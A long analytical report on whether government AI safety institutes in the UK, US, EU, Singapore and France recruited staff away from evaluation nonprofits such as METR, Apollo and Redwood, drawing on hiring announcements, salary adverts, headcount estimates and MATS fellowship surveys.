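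The institute could also use the nonprofits' knowledge without hiring their staff. By the end of October 2023 the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, which now included Apollo, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Apollo was helping the taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partners. A government that can commission work from Apollo has less reason to recruit its researchers, although working closely with them also lets the government see which ones it would like to employ.

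### How the institute describes its staff

The institute's 100-plus technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The page separately describes the policy, operations and strategy staff as having experience from the Prime Minister's office, national security, start-ups and large companies.

The New York Times gave a different list in May 2026, in an article that also ran in The Indian Express. It described roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and did not mention nonprofits. This description and the institute's could both be accurate. As with the taskforce's first recruits, "experience from" a nonprofit may mean only an internship, and a newspaper would reasonably count a former intern as coming from a university. Souly fits both descriptions.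 Neither shows whether anyone left a nonprofit job to join the institute.

The count fits parts of both accounts. Universities are the largest source, with eight of the 21. All four people from intelligence and the civil service are leaders, which is roughly what one would expect if the institute hires people from government mainly for management and policy. But the newspaper may also have meant intelligence staff in technical jobs, who would rarely have a public profile.

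None of the researchers in the table came from an AI company, but the AI Security Institute's job adverts, such as *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for Bloom's team, promise applicants colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving and Leung could account for DeepMind and OpenAI, but nobody in the table worked at Anthropic before joining. The table of ten researchers therefore probably omits a whole group of recruits. The adverts don't mention former nonprofit staff, but an employer trying to attract applicants has an obvious reason to name the famous companies first.

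Hogarth also stressed recruits from industry, writing in February 2024 of the people who had chosen to "leave industry and join us". The taskforce had said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, which it blamed on the pay, prestige and chances to learn at leading AI organisations. Its managers evidently saw the companies as their main rivals. They could still have drawn staff from nonprofits, since people who had already accepted nonprofit pay may have been easier to recruit than candidates who could go to OpenAI.

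The taskforce's measure of progress also favoured people already in the field. Hogarth tracked the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 in January 2024. Hiring a Redwood researcher with four years' experience would have raised the total by four, even if the field gained nobody, whereas a cybersecurity expert new to AI would have added nothing. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. If the two figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years each, which suggests that most of the first recruits were not new to AI. They could still have been new to AI safety, because years spent making models more capable also count as frontier experience.

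Word of mouth probably had the same effect. On a visit to the San Francisco area in 2023, Hogarth learned that AI researchers had been telling their contacts to join the taskforce. Such recruitment tends to reach people already known in the field, including those at nonprofits. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, so it could also recruit METR's staff in California.

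### Why the table cannot settle the question

The 21 people are far from a random sample. Officials announce the hiring of directors and professors but not junior engineers. Most of the researchers are known from profiles on forums and training programmes that AI safety people use, which probably makes recruits from nonprofits easier to find than recruits from banks or defence laboratories. People from intelligence are even harder to find. Transformer noted that even Beaumont, who ran the institute, has little online presence. The table may therefore overstate the share of research staff who came from nonprofits in general.

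The table may still omit people who came from the evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 40 contributors without giving their backgrounds, and most of them are not in the table.

Even a random sample of ten researchers would leave a lot of room for doubt. If one in ten of the technical staff had come from evaluation nonprofits, such a sample would include none of them about 35% of the time. Among a hundred staff, that share would be ten people, a heavy loss for groups as small as METR and Redwood.

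Classifying people by their last job also leaves out earlier work that matters for net addition. Hilton counts as a recruit from a nonprofit, but he had also worked at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for International Trade, so he was returning to the civil service. Holmes had managed data products for the finance industry before he joined MATS, so his move to MATS probably added someone to AI safety, and his later move to the institute did not. The same problem arises with people from companies. Irving had already worked on safety, but he would appear in the same column as a DeepMind researcher who was new to the field.

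The largest gap concerns what people would have done if the institute had not existed. The five researchers from universities matter most because anyone who would otherwise have entered the field at a nonprofit would be among them. Pfau studies scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly. Nonprofits and AI companies both want researchers in this area, so he might have joined either. Kirk's doctorate would have qualified him for ordinary research jobs at AI companies as well as for safety work.

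Davies is the only recruit whose other job option has been published. The New York Times wrote that he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, which suggests that the institute drew him away from industry rather than from a nonprofit. The article did not name the job or say whether he had also considered METR.

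## Where staff of the US centre, the EU AI Office and other institutes came from

If government hiring draws people out of nonprofits, the effect should be strongest where the institute is large and the nonprofits are nearby. The UK institute meets both conditions, with more than 100 technical staff and Apollo in the same city. The US centre is in the same country as METR and Redwood but has only a small budget. The EU AI Office is large, but METR, Redwood and Apollo are based outside the EU. Singapore and France set up their institutes within public research bodies that already had staff.

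The US centre has probably taken fewer people from nonprofits than the UK institute did, as we would expect from that reasoning. But its recruits included the best-known nonprofit researcher to join any of these institutes.

### Paul Christiano's move

On 16 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, chiefly for abilities that matter to national security. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and started the evaluation project that became METR. Before founding ARC, he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

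Christiano moved directly from ARC, which, like Redwood, is a research group. It does mathematical research on how neural networks behave. METR, the evaluation nonprofit that people often link him with, does not seem to have lost a member of staff through his move, because it had already announced its separation from ARC.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is tiny, though, with five full-time researchers on its staff page, including Christiano. If it was about that size in 2024, losing its founder also meant losing a fifth of its researchers. ARC could not replace him quickly, because it had paused hiring for its theory team that January. His departure probably did not cause the pause, which came three months before the announcement, unless he had told his colleagues well in advance.

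The Alignment Research Center's research seems to have survived. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), one of its researchers wrote that the center's theoretical work had advanced faster that year than at any time since 2022, when the researcher first interned there, and attributed most of this to a narrower goal.

ARC wants to use the structure of an AI model's network to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes would almost always give a count of zero if they are very rare. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so random testing would need about that many runs to estimate it. Someone who knew that the failures were independent could estimate the chance of each one separately and multiply the results,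 which would take about three million runs.

Real networks are far more complicated, and ARC expects that explanations of them will be too complex for people to follow, so it is looking for algorithms that can use such explanations. In 2025 it found one that does as well as random sampling on a few mathematical problems, though none involves a network close to the size of a commercial model.

This is ARC's view of its own work, in a post that also invited readers to apply for jobs there. Nobody can say how fast the research would have gone with Christiano there full-time. He also seems to have kept up some of the work while in government, since ARC names him as a collaborator on research that was online by May 2026. The same post thanks Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute for his comments, so although ARC lost a researcher to government, it also got some help from researchers there.

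In the second half of 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. ARC had therefore gone without most of its founder's time for a little over two years. He still works for the US centre one day a week as a special government employee, a status for people who serve the government part-time or for short periods. On his website, he describes himself as a technical adviser to the centre and its former technical lead.

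In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says that, to avoid conflicts of interest, he will not work on any OpenAI matters or any model evaluations as an adviser to the centre. So he can no longer do the work the centre originally hired him for.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next year and 15% in the next three. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it acts well. In two and a half years he has worked for a nonprofit and a government institute and joined the board that oversees a company, apparently choosing each for the good he could do there. If the US institute had not existed in 2024, he might have stayed at ARC or gone somewhere else.

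### The other American leaders

The Commerce Department named director Elizabeth Kelly and chief technology officer Elham Tabassi in February 2024, and five other leaders, including Christiano, in April.

| Leader | Role at the US institute | Previous main post |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Economic policy adviser at the White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
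| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | ARC |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Director of an AI division at the University of Southern California |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer of another Commerce Department agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Professor of political science at Stanford |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |

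Four of the seven came from the federal government, two from universities and one from a nonprofit. The UK institute's leaders had similar backgrounds, with one in eleven from a nonprofit.

METR would have had little reason to recruit most of the others. Campbell had managed internal operations at a 300-person agency and worked on its COVID response. Russell had spent more than a decade running research programmes for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Reich was on leave from Stanford, which could expect him back. Latonero had once advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, but he came to the institute from the White House. A looser count that included anyone with nonprofit experience would have added him and doubled the nonprofits' share.

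The centre's later directors did not come from AI safety nonprofits either. Collin Burns took over in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Fall had spent his career at the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department and MITRE, where he was a vice-president for three years, according to Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. MITRE is legally a nonprofit, but it runs research centres for the federal government and has little in common with METR. Fall had also already left MITRE to become an adviser in the Commerce Department.

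NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since Fall resigned. In November 2026 the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the news aggregator Head Topics.

The centre does not appear to have publicly named a successor to Christiano as technical lead. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relied on a report in The Information. The officials' names are not public, so they may include whoever now runs the testing.

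This turmoil probably makes the centre less likely to draw staff away from nonprofits. A METR researcher considering a move there in late 2026 could not know who would be in charge six months later, or whether the centre would publish their results. Burns's removal also gives people with links to Anthropic a reason to hesitate before joining.

### The ordinary staff

Less is known about the people below the leaders. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter article from early 2025, gives a rare description of them. Its author thought that most of the staff worried about catastrophic risks from AI, rather than mainly about bias and misinformation.

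That suggests the institute recruited from the same community as METR and Redwood, but it does not show that it recruited from either organisation. A Google engineer who was worried about catastrophic risks would fit the description, as would a new graduate. The article names no recruits.

Virtually all of the staff were also on probation, according to the same article. That made them easier to dismiss when NIST cut staff in 2025. Nearly everyone was therefore new to their job, though not necessarily new to government, because federal employees can also be on probation after a promotion or a transfer between agencies.

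The centre's budget, which Head Topics put at $10 million a year, limits how many people it could have taken. If the centre spent all of that on staff, at an assumed $250,000 each including benefits and office space, it could employ 40 people. It also has to pay for testing, so the real limit is lower.

### How federal hiring rules limit the draw

The US government also hires slowly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines how the government could bring in outside AI specialists during a crisis. It reports that even the faster routes usually take three to six months. The study is about short-term appointments, but it notes that permanent hiring also often involves long recruitment and rigid procedures.

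Security clearances can add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and one at the highest level can take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get the clearances that this work often requires, which excludes many of the AI specialists in the US. The UK institute, by contrast, can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. Past drug use can also disqualify or deter applicants. According to the study, this is likely to matter most in places like Silicon Valley.

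Delays of this length probably reduce the number of diverted entrants more than the number of direct moves. Suppose a graduate has an offer from METR that expires in three weeks, and a government offer might follow in five months. The graduate will take METR's offer unless they have savings and strongly prefer government. Someone already at METR can wait much more easily, because they keep their salary while the paperwork goes through.

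The rules also affect which employers lose staff. The study examined three hiring routes in detail:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow people from universities, nonprofits and other public bodies and share the cost of their pay. It excludes for-profit companies.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to people from companies, but the people appointed may not do work that regular employees already do.
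- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the person's usual employer.

The first route could make nonprofits a more convenient source of staff than AI companies. Federal ethics rules have a similar effect. Many company researchers own shares or options in their employer, which can create a conflict of interest, and selling them for a short government appointment is unattractive. Researchers at nonprofits are much less likely to have this problem. The rules therefore keep the total number of recruits small, but may increase the share who come from nonprofits.

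Staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act normally return, so the nonprofit loses them only temporarily. Apollo may no longer be eligible to lend staff this way because it has become a company.

The Institute for Law & AI also recommended two arrangements that would leave specialists in their usual jobs most of the time. The government could sign contracts in advance with organisations that have the right staff, and it could set up a national reserve corps of specialists who have already passed security checks and can be called up in an emergency. A reserve corps would take little staff time from nonprofits in a normal month, but in a crisis it could take several of their best people at once.

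According to the study, employers might resist lending staff just when they need them most. A call-up after the Hugging Face attack, for example, could have deprived the public of METR and Redwood's independent account of it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office inside its existing department for digital policy, and many of the office's staff already worked there. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, was a senior Commission official responsible for AI before the office existed. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, whom METR and Apollo would mostly not be trying to hire.

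The Commission began advertising for technology specialists in March 2024. It offered them posts as contract agents, who are temporary staff on a fixed pay scale, so it cannot raise an individual offer to match one from an AI company. It can, however, offer them a role in enforcing the AI Act, a legal power that no nonprofit has.

Contract agents normally have to be citizens of an EU country. This rules out most of the Americans at METR and Redwood and the British researchers at Apollo, but not, for example, a German who works at Apollo in London. For staff in Berkeley, taking a job in Brussels would also mean moving to another country.

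For nonprofits, losing potential recruits to the AI Office therefore seems a bigger risk than losing current staff to it. A French or Dutch machine learning graduate who wants to work on AI safety might once have applied to Apollo, and can now apply to the AI Office without leaving the EU. How often this happens is unknown, because the Commission does not appear to publish where its technology specialists worked before or which other jobs they considered.

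### Institutes built on existing public bodies

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 to study technologies that help people trust digital systems, such as ways to analyse data without exposing private information, so it already had researchers when it took on the new role.

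France did something similar in January 2025 with its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). The institute, which is not a separate legal entity, coordinates the work of the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms.

No public record appears to show that either institute recruited from METR, Apollo, Redwood or a similar group. Neither government needed to hire many people to get started, and both were far from the main evaluation nonprofits. The lack of known recruits is therefore consistent with the idea that institutes draw more staff from nonprofits when they hire more people and are closer to them. This is weak evidence, though, because neither institute publishes full staff histories, and a few later recruits from nonprofits could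 easily have gone unnoticed.

Building an institute on an existing body can still add people to AI safety. If an engineer at the French testing laboratory moves from testing medical devices to testing language models, the field gains a person from medical device testing rather than from a nonprofit. The British government could not have staffed its taskforce this way, because its science department had almost no AI researchers.

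Few people who test software security or measuring instruments will have evaluated advanced AI models, though. If Singapore or France wants to do much of that work, it will have to train its own staff or hire from the same small pool of experienced evaluators as everyone else.

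## Headcounts, pay and vacancies since 2023

The two main outside evaluators, METR and Apollo, grew while the UK institute was hiring. METR still says it cannot find enough good people, though it advertises much higher salaries than the institute has advertised. If another employer is outbidding METR, it is almost certainly an AI company. But headcounts cannot show how large METR would be if governments had never opened institutes, and METR's vacancies have several possible causes.

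### Staff numbers

The table lists the UK institute alongside METR, Apollo, Redwood and FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that does AI safety research. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | — | — | 31 | about 35 |
| Apollo | started in May | — | 19 | — |
| Redwood | — | — | 10 | — |
| FAR.AI | — | — | 15 | — |
| UK institute, technical staff | 1 in June | 23 in February, over 30 in May | 50 | more than 100 |

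METR's 2026 figure comes from a Business Insider report summarised in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The institute reported its own figures for 2023, 2024 and 2026, starting from the single AI researcher Hogarth found in the science department.

All the 2025 figures come from a count that someone in the field made in September 2025. The author searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI search tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. The results are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count. The list also includes one research group twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

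The count probably also missed many of the UK institute's staff. It included 50 technical staff and 25 others, while the institute now claims more than 100 technical staff. Some of the difference may be growth over the past year, but the institute publishes few names, so its staff are hard to count from its website.

METR's increase from 31 to about 35 people is also too small to interpret. According to the same count, the number of people in technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. At that rate METR would have had 36 people by the summer of 2026, and a difference of one person is well within the error of both figures.

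There is no sign in METR's output that it has become weaker. Its *Updates* page has eight entries from March to early November 2026 in which METR tested or reviewed a company's models, monitoring or risk reports, and only two from 2025. The comparison is loose because the page leaves out at least one publication, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. But a group that had lost its best evaluators would struggle to keep up that pace, though METR could have done even more with people who went to government instead.

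### How much the growth rules out

The field has grown far too much for the institutes' hiring to have been a simple transfer from a fixed number of workers. It grew from about 400 people in 2022, before any of the institutes existed, to about 1,100 in 2025, according to the same author's estimates. The UK institute, the US centre and the EU AI Office accounted for 135 people in the 2025 count, so all other employers together grew from about 400 people to about 965.

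The same figures give a rough upper limit on the harm. If all 135 government staff would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the field, and nobody refilled their places, the other employers would have been about 14% larger without the institutes. Assuming 100 technical staff at the UK institute instead of 50 raises the figure to 19%. The true loss across the field should be smaller, since some government staff, such as Nate Burnikell, would probably never have worked on AI safety otherwise. These estimates are based on headcount, so they leave out the extra damage when a team leader leaves.

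The largest possible effect is much greater for the evaluators alone. METR and Apollo had 50 people between them in the 2025 count, the same number as the UK institute's technical staff. If all of those staff would otherwise have joined METR or Apollo, the two groups would have been twice their size. Many would have gone to companies or universities instead, but a small effect on the whole field could still be a large one on evaluators. If even one in five would have joined METR or Apollo, the two groups would have had 10 more people, an increase of a fifth.

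New safety organisations may have taken more people from the evaluators than government did. The 2025 count lists 20 technical groups that started in 2024 or 2025. They have 107 people in total, more than twice the count's figure for the UK institute's technical staff. The largest were Goodfire, with 29 people, and Transluce, with 15, which both study the inner workings of AI models. Two of the 20, a university group and a team at Meta, might have done similar work anyway, but they have only eight people between them. Hiring by the new groups could also explain METR's or Apollo's slow growth, so blaming the institute requires a reason to think these groups mattered less.

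### What the employers pay

In late 2023 the UK institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, or about $106,000 to $169,000 at $1.25 to the pound. METR already paid more than that, and has raised its pay substantially since.

Two METR job adverts from March 2026 give pay ranges for research and technical staff. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was for someone who could also manage researchers, and METR said it might pay exceptional candidates much more than the stated maximum. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) had the higher range and is probably the source of the $503,000 figure that newspapers reported.

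AI companies seldom disclose safety researchers' total compensation. The nearest comparison is OpenAI's pay for robotics staff, which Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Will Pay You a $500,000 Salary Plus Equity* took from the company's job adverts in September 2026. Robotics engineers have different skills, so their pay is only a rough guide to what OpenAI would offer someone from METR.

| Employer and post | Date of advert | Base salary |
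|---|---|---|
| UK institute | late 2023 | £85,000–£135,000 (about $106,000–$169,000) |
| METR, early advert | late 2023 | $158,000–$276,000 |
| METR, research scientist | by May 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, research engineer | by May 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, manager | by May 2024 | $209,000–$555,000 |
| METR, research | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
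| OpenAI, robotics software engineer | September 2026 | $255,000–$325,000, plus shares and bonuses |
| OpenAI, all robotics posts | September 2026 | $177,000–$500,000, plus shares and bonuses |

METR was already offering managers up to $555,000 in 2024, more than the $503,000 maximum that attracted attention in 2026. Between the 2024 research engineer advert and the higher-paying of the two March 2026 adverts, the minimum rose by 59% and the maximum by 20%. Part of the rise may reflect a search for more experienced people, since the job titles also changed.

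METR sets its salaries by what AI companies pay, promising base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page. It also offers 21 weeks of parental leave, close to the 24 at OpenAI. If METR had been losing staff to the UK institute over money, it could have kept them with a much smaller raise than matching AI companies would require.

### What each choice costs

In late 2023, the middle of the salary range was $217,000 a year at METR and about $137,500 at the UK institute. A researcher with mid-range offers from both who chose the institute would have given up nearly $80,000 a year, more than a third of the METR salary.

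The institute may pay more now, but to match even the lowest salary in METR's March 2026 adverts, it would have to pay about £200,000 at the same exchange rate, almost 50% more than its 2023 maximum.

The choice between METR and an AI company depends mostly on shares. At the top of the two 2026 ranges, METR's and OpenAI's base salaries are within about $3,000 of each other, so a researcher who picks METR gives up the value of the shares and bonuses. If that were $300,000 a year (an invented figure), it would be more than a third of the OpenAI package. In the middle of the range, METR's salary is about $104,000 higher than the OpenAI robotics software engineer's, so the company job pays better only if the shares and bonuses are worth more than that. METR's president, Chris Painter, made the same comparison in the Business Insider report. According to a fuller Chinese account of that report,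 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), he said that METR's pay was close to the companies' but did not include shares.

The UK institute therefore almost certainly cannot outbid METR for staff, although an AI company can. Cahuc and colleagues found significant crowding out only where public jobs offered similar work and better pay or conditions, so METR is unlikely to lose staff to the institute over pay. The institute could still attract them with access to ministers and secret information, which some people will take a large pay cut to get.

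Smaller nonprofits may be more likely to lose staff to the institute. A group that paid two-thirds of METR's late-2023 range would have offered about £84,000 to £147,000, almost the same as the institute. At equal pay, a researcher might well prefer the government-funded employer. Apollo's salaries also matter more than METR's to someone who wants to stay in London, because METR is in Berkeley.

### METR's trouble with recruiting

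Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider that the group could raise the money it needed but was held back by a lack of suitable people. Ideally, she said, METR would be many times its present size. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said in the same article that the shortage limited how many questions the group could study, especially about how AI models reason internally. 金融界 reported that he would have liked the whole field to have ten times as many people.

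METR's finances support Barnes on the first point. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. At an assumed cost of $500,000 a year per employee, including benefits and office space, that would pay 35 people for about four years. METR also has to pay for computing, but it could clearly afford a larger staff.

Earlier in the year METR had sounded more positive about hiring. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, "strong interest from candidates" had helped it hire researchers from top doctoral programmes. It had also given permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors and recruited a chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit.

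Both accounts are slanted. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters, who like to hear that their money is paying for good staff, and Barnes was arguing that society should spend far more on testing AI. But they could both be true, because METR may have plenty of strong applicants with new doctorates and very few who could lead a project. That would fit the shortage of experienced supervisors that employers report in surveys. The UK institute also recruits heavily from universities, but if it is diverting people with new doctorates from METR, it has left enough of them for METR to make several good hires in four months.

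The adverts are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem. METR posted one of them on 10 March 2026, and a job site still had it on 12 June. The long listing doesn't show that METR struggled to fill the post, because its adverts from 2023 and 2024 had no closing date either, and it considered applications as they came in. It may have hired several people through one advert and left it up to find more. A copy of 80,000 Hours' *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* page from May 2026 listed four open roles, which is not many for a group of 35 that wants to grow.

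METR is also selective. Its recruitment can include a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and about two days of trial work at the office. It could be short of people who can pass every stage even with the long queue of capable applicants that the founder in the 2023 argument described. METR could presumably fill its posts faster by lowering its standard, but its reports would be less useful.

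### Why METR is short of people

Competition from government could explain METR's vacancies, but so could competition from AI companies or a shortage of people who have the skills yet. Any of the three would leave METR with money it could not spend on staff.

Demand for METR's work has also jumped. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked it for help in understanding AI, according to 金融界. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR began looking for a specialist in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins. In *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) gave the salary as $402,048 to $578,583. He was mocking the advert, but the range is in line with those in METR's other recent adverts. METR was competing with security firms and government cyber agencies for this specialist, and might have had trouble filling the post even if no AI institute existed.

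Painter thought more AI company employees might join METR if the rules for the industry were clearer, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people METR wants already work at AI companies. A law requiring outside audits, which Congress was discussing, would bring in some of them but also give METR much more work.

Turmoil at the US centre in 2025 and 2026 made it a much less attractive place to work. If the centre had been METR's main rival for staff, METR should have found hiring easier by the summer of 2026. Instead, Barnes was describing a lack of people as METR's main constraint. But the centre was always small (10 staff in the 2025 count), so its troubles could have freed only a few people, and growing demand elsewhere could have absorbed them.

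### London against California

Location should help show whether government or the AI companies competed more strongly for staff. The UK institute does most of its hiring in London, where Apollo is, while METR, Redwood and FAR.AI are near the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo should therefore have had more trouble growing than METR if government was the stronger competitor, and less if the companies were.

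On the available numbers, Apollo and METR grew at similar rates. Apollo grew from no staff in May 2023 to 19 people in September 2025, or about eight a year. METR began in 2022 and had 31 people by the same date, or about ten a year. The institute did not stop Apollo from growing, even though both were in the same city and the institute was expanding at its fastest. METR's slightly faster growth could be due to funding as easily as to the institute competing with Apollo for staff, because METR won a large grant in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by TED.

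London and California are also less separate than the comparison requires. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Apollo competes for staff with a rich company as well as the institute, and the institute has an office in San Francisco. Researchers can also move between the two places. The institute can sponsor British visas, and METR says it can probably sponsor American visas that are exempt from the annual limit. Most companies have to compete for visas under that limit, which gives METR an advantage in hiring foreign researchers.

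In its late-2023 job advert, METR preferred people in Berkeley but accepted remote work. By August 2026 it wanted technical staff in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, and asked applicants to say if that was a problem. A Londoner who could have worked for METR from home in 2023 would now normally have to move to the US. The office requirement may therefore explain part of METR's staff shortage, and some of the people it ruled out may be working at the UK institute.

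A better comparison would measure how long similar posts in both places took to fill before and after the institute's main bursts of hiring. Even then, two or three resignations for personal reasons could reverse the result, because METR and Apollo had 50 people between them in 2025.

Records of declined offers would be more useful. They would show whether METR loses its preferred candidates mostly to companies such as Anthropic or to the UK institute. If METR hardly ever finds anyone it wants to hire, the problem is a shortage of skills. METR and Apollo must know where at least some of the people who declined their offers went, but neither appears to have published this.

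## What surveys of trainees and employers show

Training fellowships could supply some of the evidence that METR and Apollo have not published. Nonprofits and government institutes both hire their graduates, so the fellowships are in touch with many people who had to choose between the two. The available figures suggest that many more junior people want to work in AI safety than employers can supervise, and employers say they are short of senior staff. Losing a team leader to government therefore probably hurts a nonprofit much more than losing a promising graduate. But no fellowship appears to have published a reliable count of how many of its alumni went to government and how many to nonprofits.

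### The fellowship that supplies both sides

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, places new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, calls MATS the world's largest source of new AI safety researchers, with 446 alumni. According to MATS, its alumni include Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and took part in the winter of 2022–23, and Joseph Bloom of the UK institute.

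According to MATS, its mentors include staff of the UK institute, METR, Apollo and Redwood. After working with fellows for twelve weeks, mentors have a good idea of whom to hire, so those from the institute and METR can each recruit fellows the other organization might have wanted. The program also reduces the loss to nonprofits when an experienced researcher leaves one for the institute, because that researcher can still train people whom nonprofits later hire.

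Most MATS fellows are at the start of their careers. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd reported that the 90 fellows in summer 2024 had an average age of 27 and that 12 had finished a doctorate. MATS's records are therefore mainly useful for finding new entrants whom government institutes drew away from nonprofits, and contain little information about experienced staff who left METR or Apollo.

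### Where the alumni went

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them work for a group of employers that includes the UK institute, METR, Apollo, Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS gave only the combined total, so we can't tell how many work at the UK institute. The 80% figure would also be the same if every alumnus at METR had gone to the institute instead, because both jobs count as AI safety.

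MATS published the figure in an advert for the programme, without explaining how it had traced people or what counted as safety work. If alumni reported their own jobs, the figure is probably too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to keep in touch.

An earlier MATS survey shows how much late replies can change a result. In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24. In the published results, one of the 72 respondents (about 1%) said they were working to make AI systems more capable. Kidd later explained that two more people had given that answer but had replied too late. Adding them would have raised the share to about 4%, but he thought that would mislead readers because the results also left out several other alumni who had replied late.

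MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. An analysis of 106 of them on a website about MATS breaks down employers by cohort. The analysis names no author or responsible organisation, but whoever wrote it evidently had access to MATS's internal data, because the site also examines applicants' test scores and advises on how to select the next cohort.

The analysis is also too inconsistent to rely on. In its table, about 101 of the 106 people across all cohorts worked at an AI safety organisation, and about 86 worked at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. The two groups can overlap because these companies have safety teams, but the table places all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at frontier labs, which is very hard to believe. The text also gives a lower share for AI safety organisations than the table does,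 at 50 to 80% or more depending on the cohort. The author may have misread the answers when sorting them into categories.

The table has no column for government, although the author lists government among the types of employer in the data. MATS could therefore probably work out the government share for each cohort. That share would be only a rough guide, because each cohort had 4 to 20 respondents, so one person's job could change its result by 5 to 25 percentage points. The author also warns that mostly engaged and successful alumni chose to reply. Government staff who cannot discuss their work may have been less likely to reply, which would understate the government share.

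It is therefore unknown whether the government share rose after the institutes opened, or whether the nonprofit share fell.

### Who would take a government job

Kidd wrote that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute and that several already worked at the UK's. This is some of the best evidence that the institutes and the nonprofits recruit from the same group of newcomers, since a nonprofit evaluator hiring junior staff would want many of the same people.

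But expressing interest in an employer requires no commitment, and Kidd did not report how many alumni preferred government to a nonprofit. Someone interested in the UK institute may be just as interested in METR or Anthropic. If that person gets offers from all three and chooses the institute, their second choice may just as easily have been Anthropic as METR.

Many fellows do seem to have preferred the companies. Some fellows continue their research in an extension that runs for several months after the main programme. MATS wrote in a review of the spring 2024 extension that most fellows were aiming for a job at a frontier lab, but that it had found no clear case of anyone who got one that way. A fellow like this who later joined the UK institute might say they had turned down a career at OpenAI, when their real alternative was a nonprofit or another year of independent research. A survey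 of the institute's recruits would therefore need to ask which jobs they were offered as well as which they wanted.

METR's salaries are far above those the UK institute has advertised, so the fellows' attitude to pay also matters. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, after 85% of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept the lower amount. Kidd has argued that low pay helps select people who care about the work, and he described the alumni interested in the institutes as happy to earn government wages.

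METR's higher pay may therefore protect it less from losing new researchers than one would expect from the salaries. But people often accept low pay for 12 weeks of training that they would not accept for ten years, especially once they have children or a mortgage. The researchers most willing to work for government wages are probably the juniors whom nonprofits can replace most easily.
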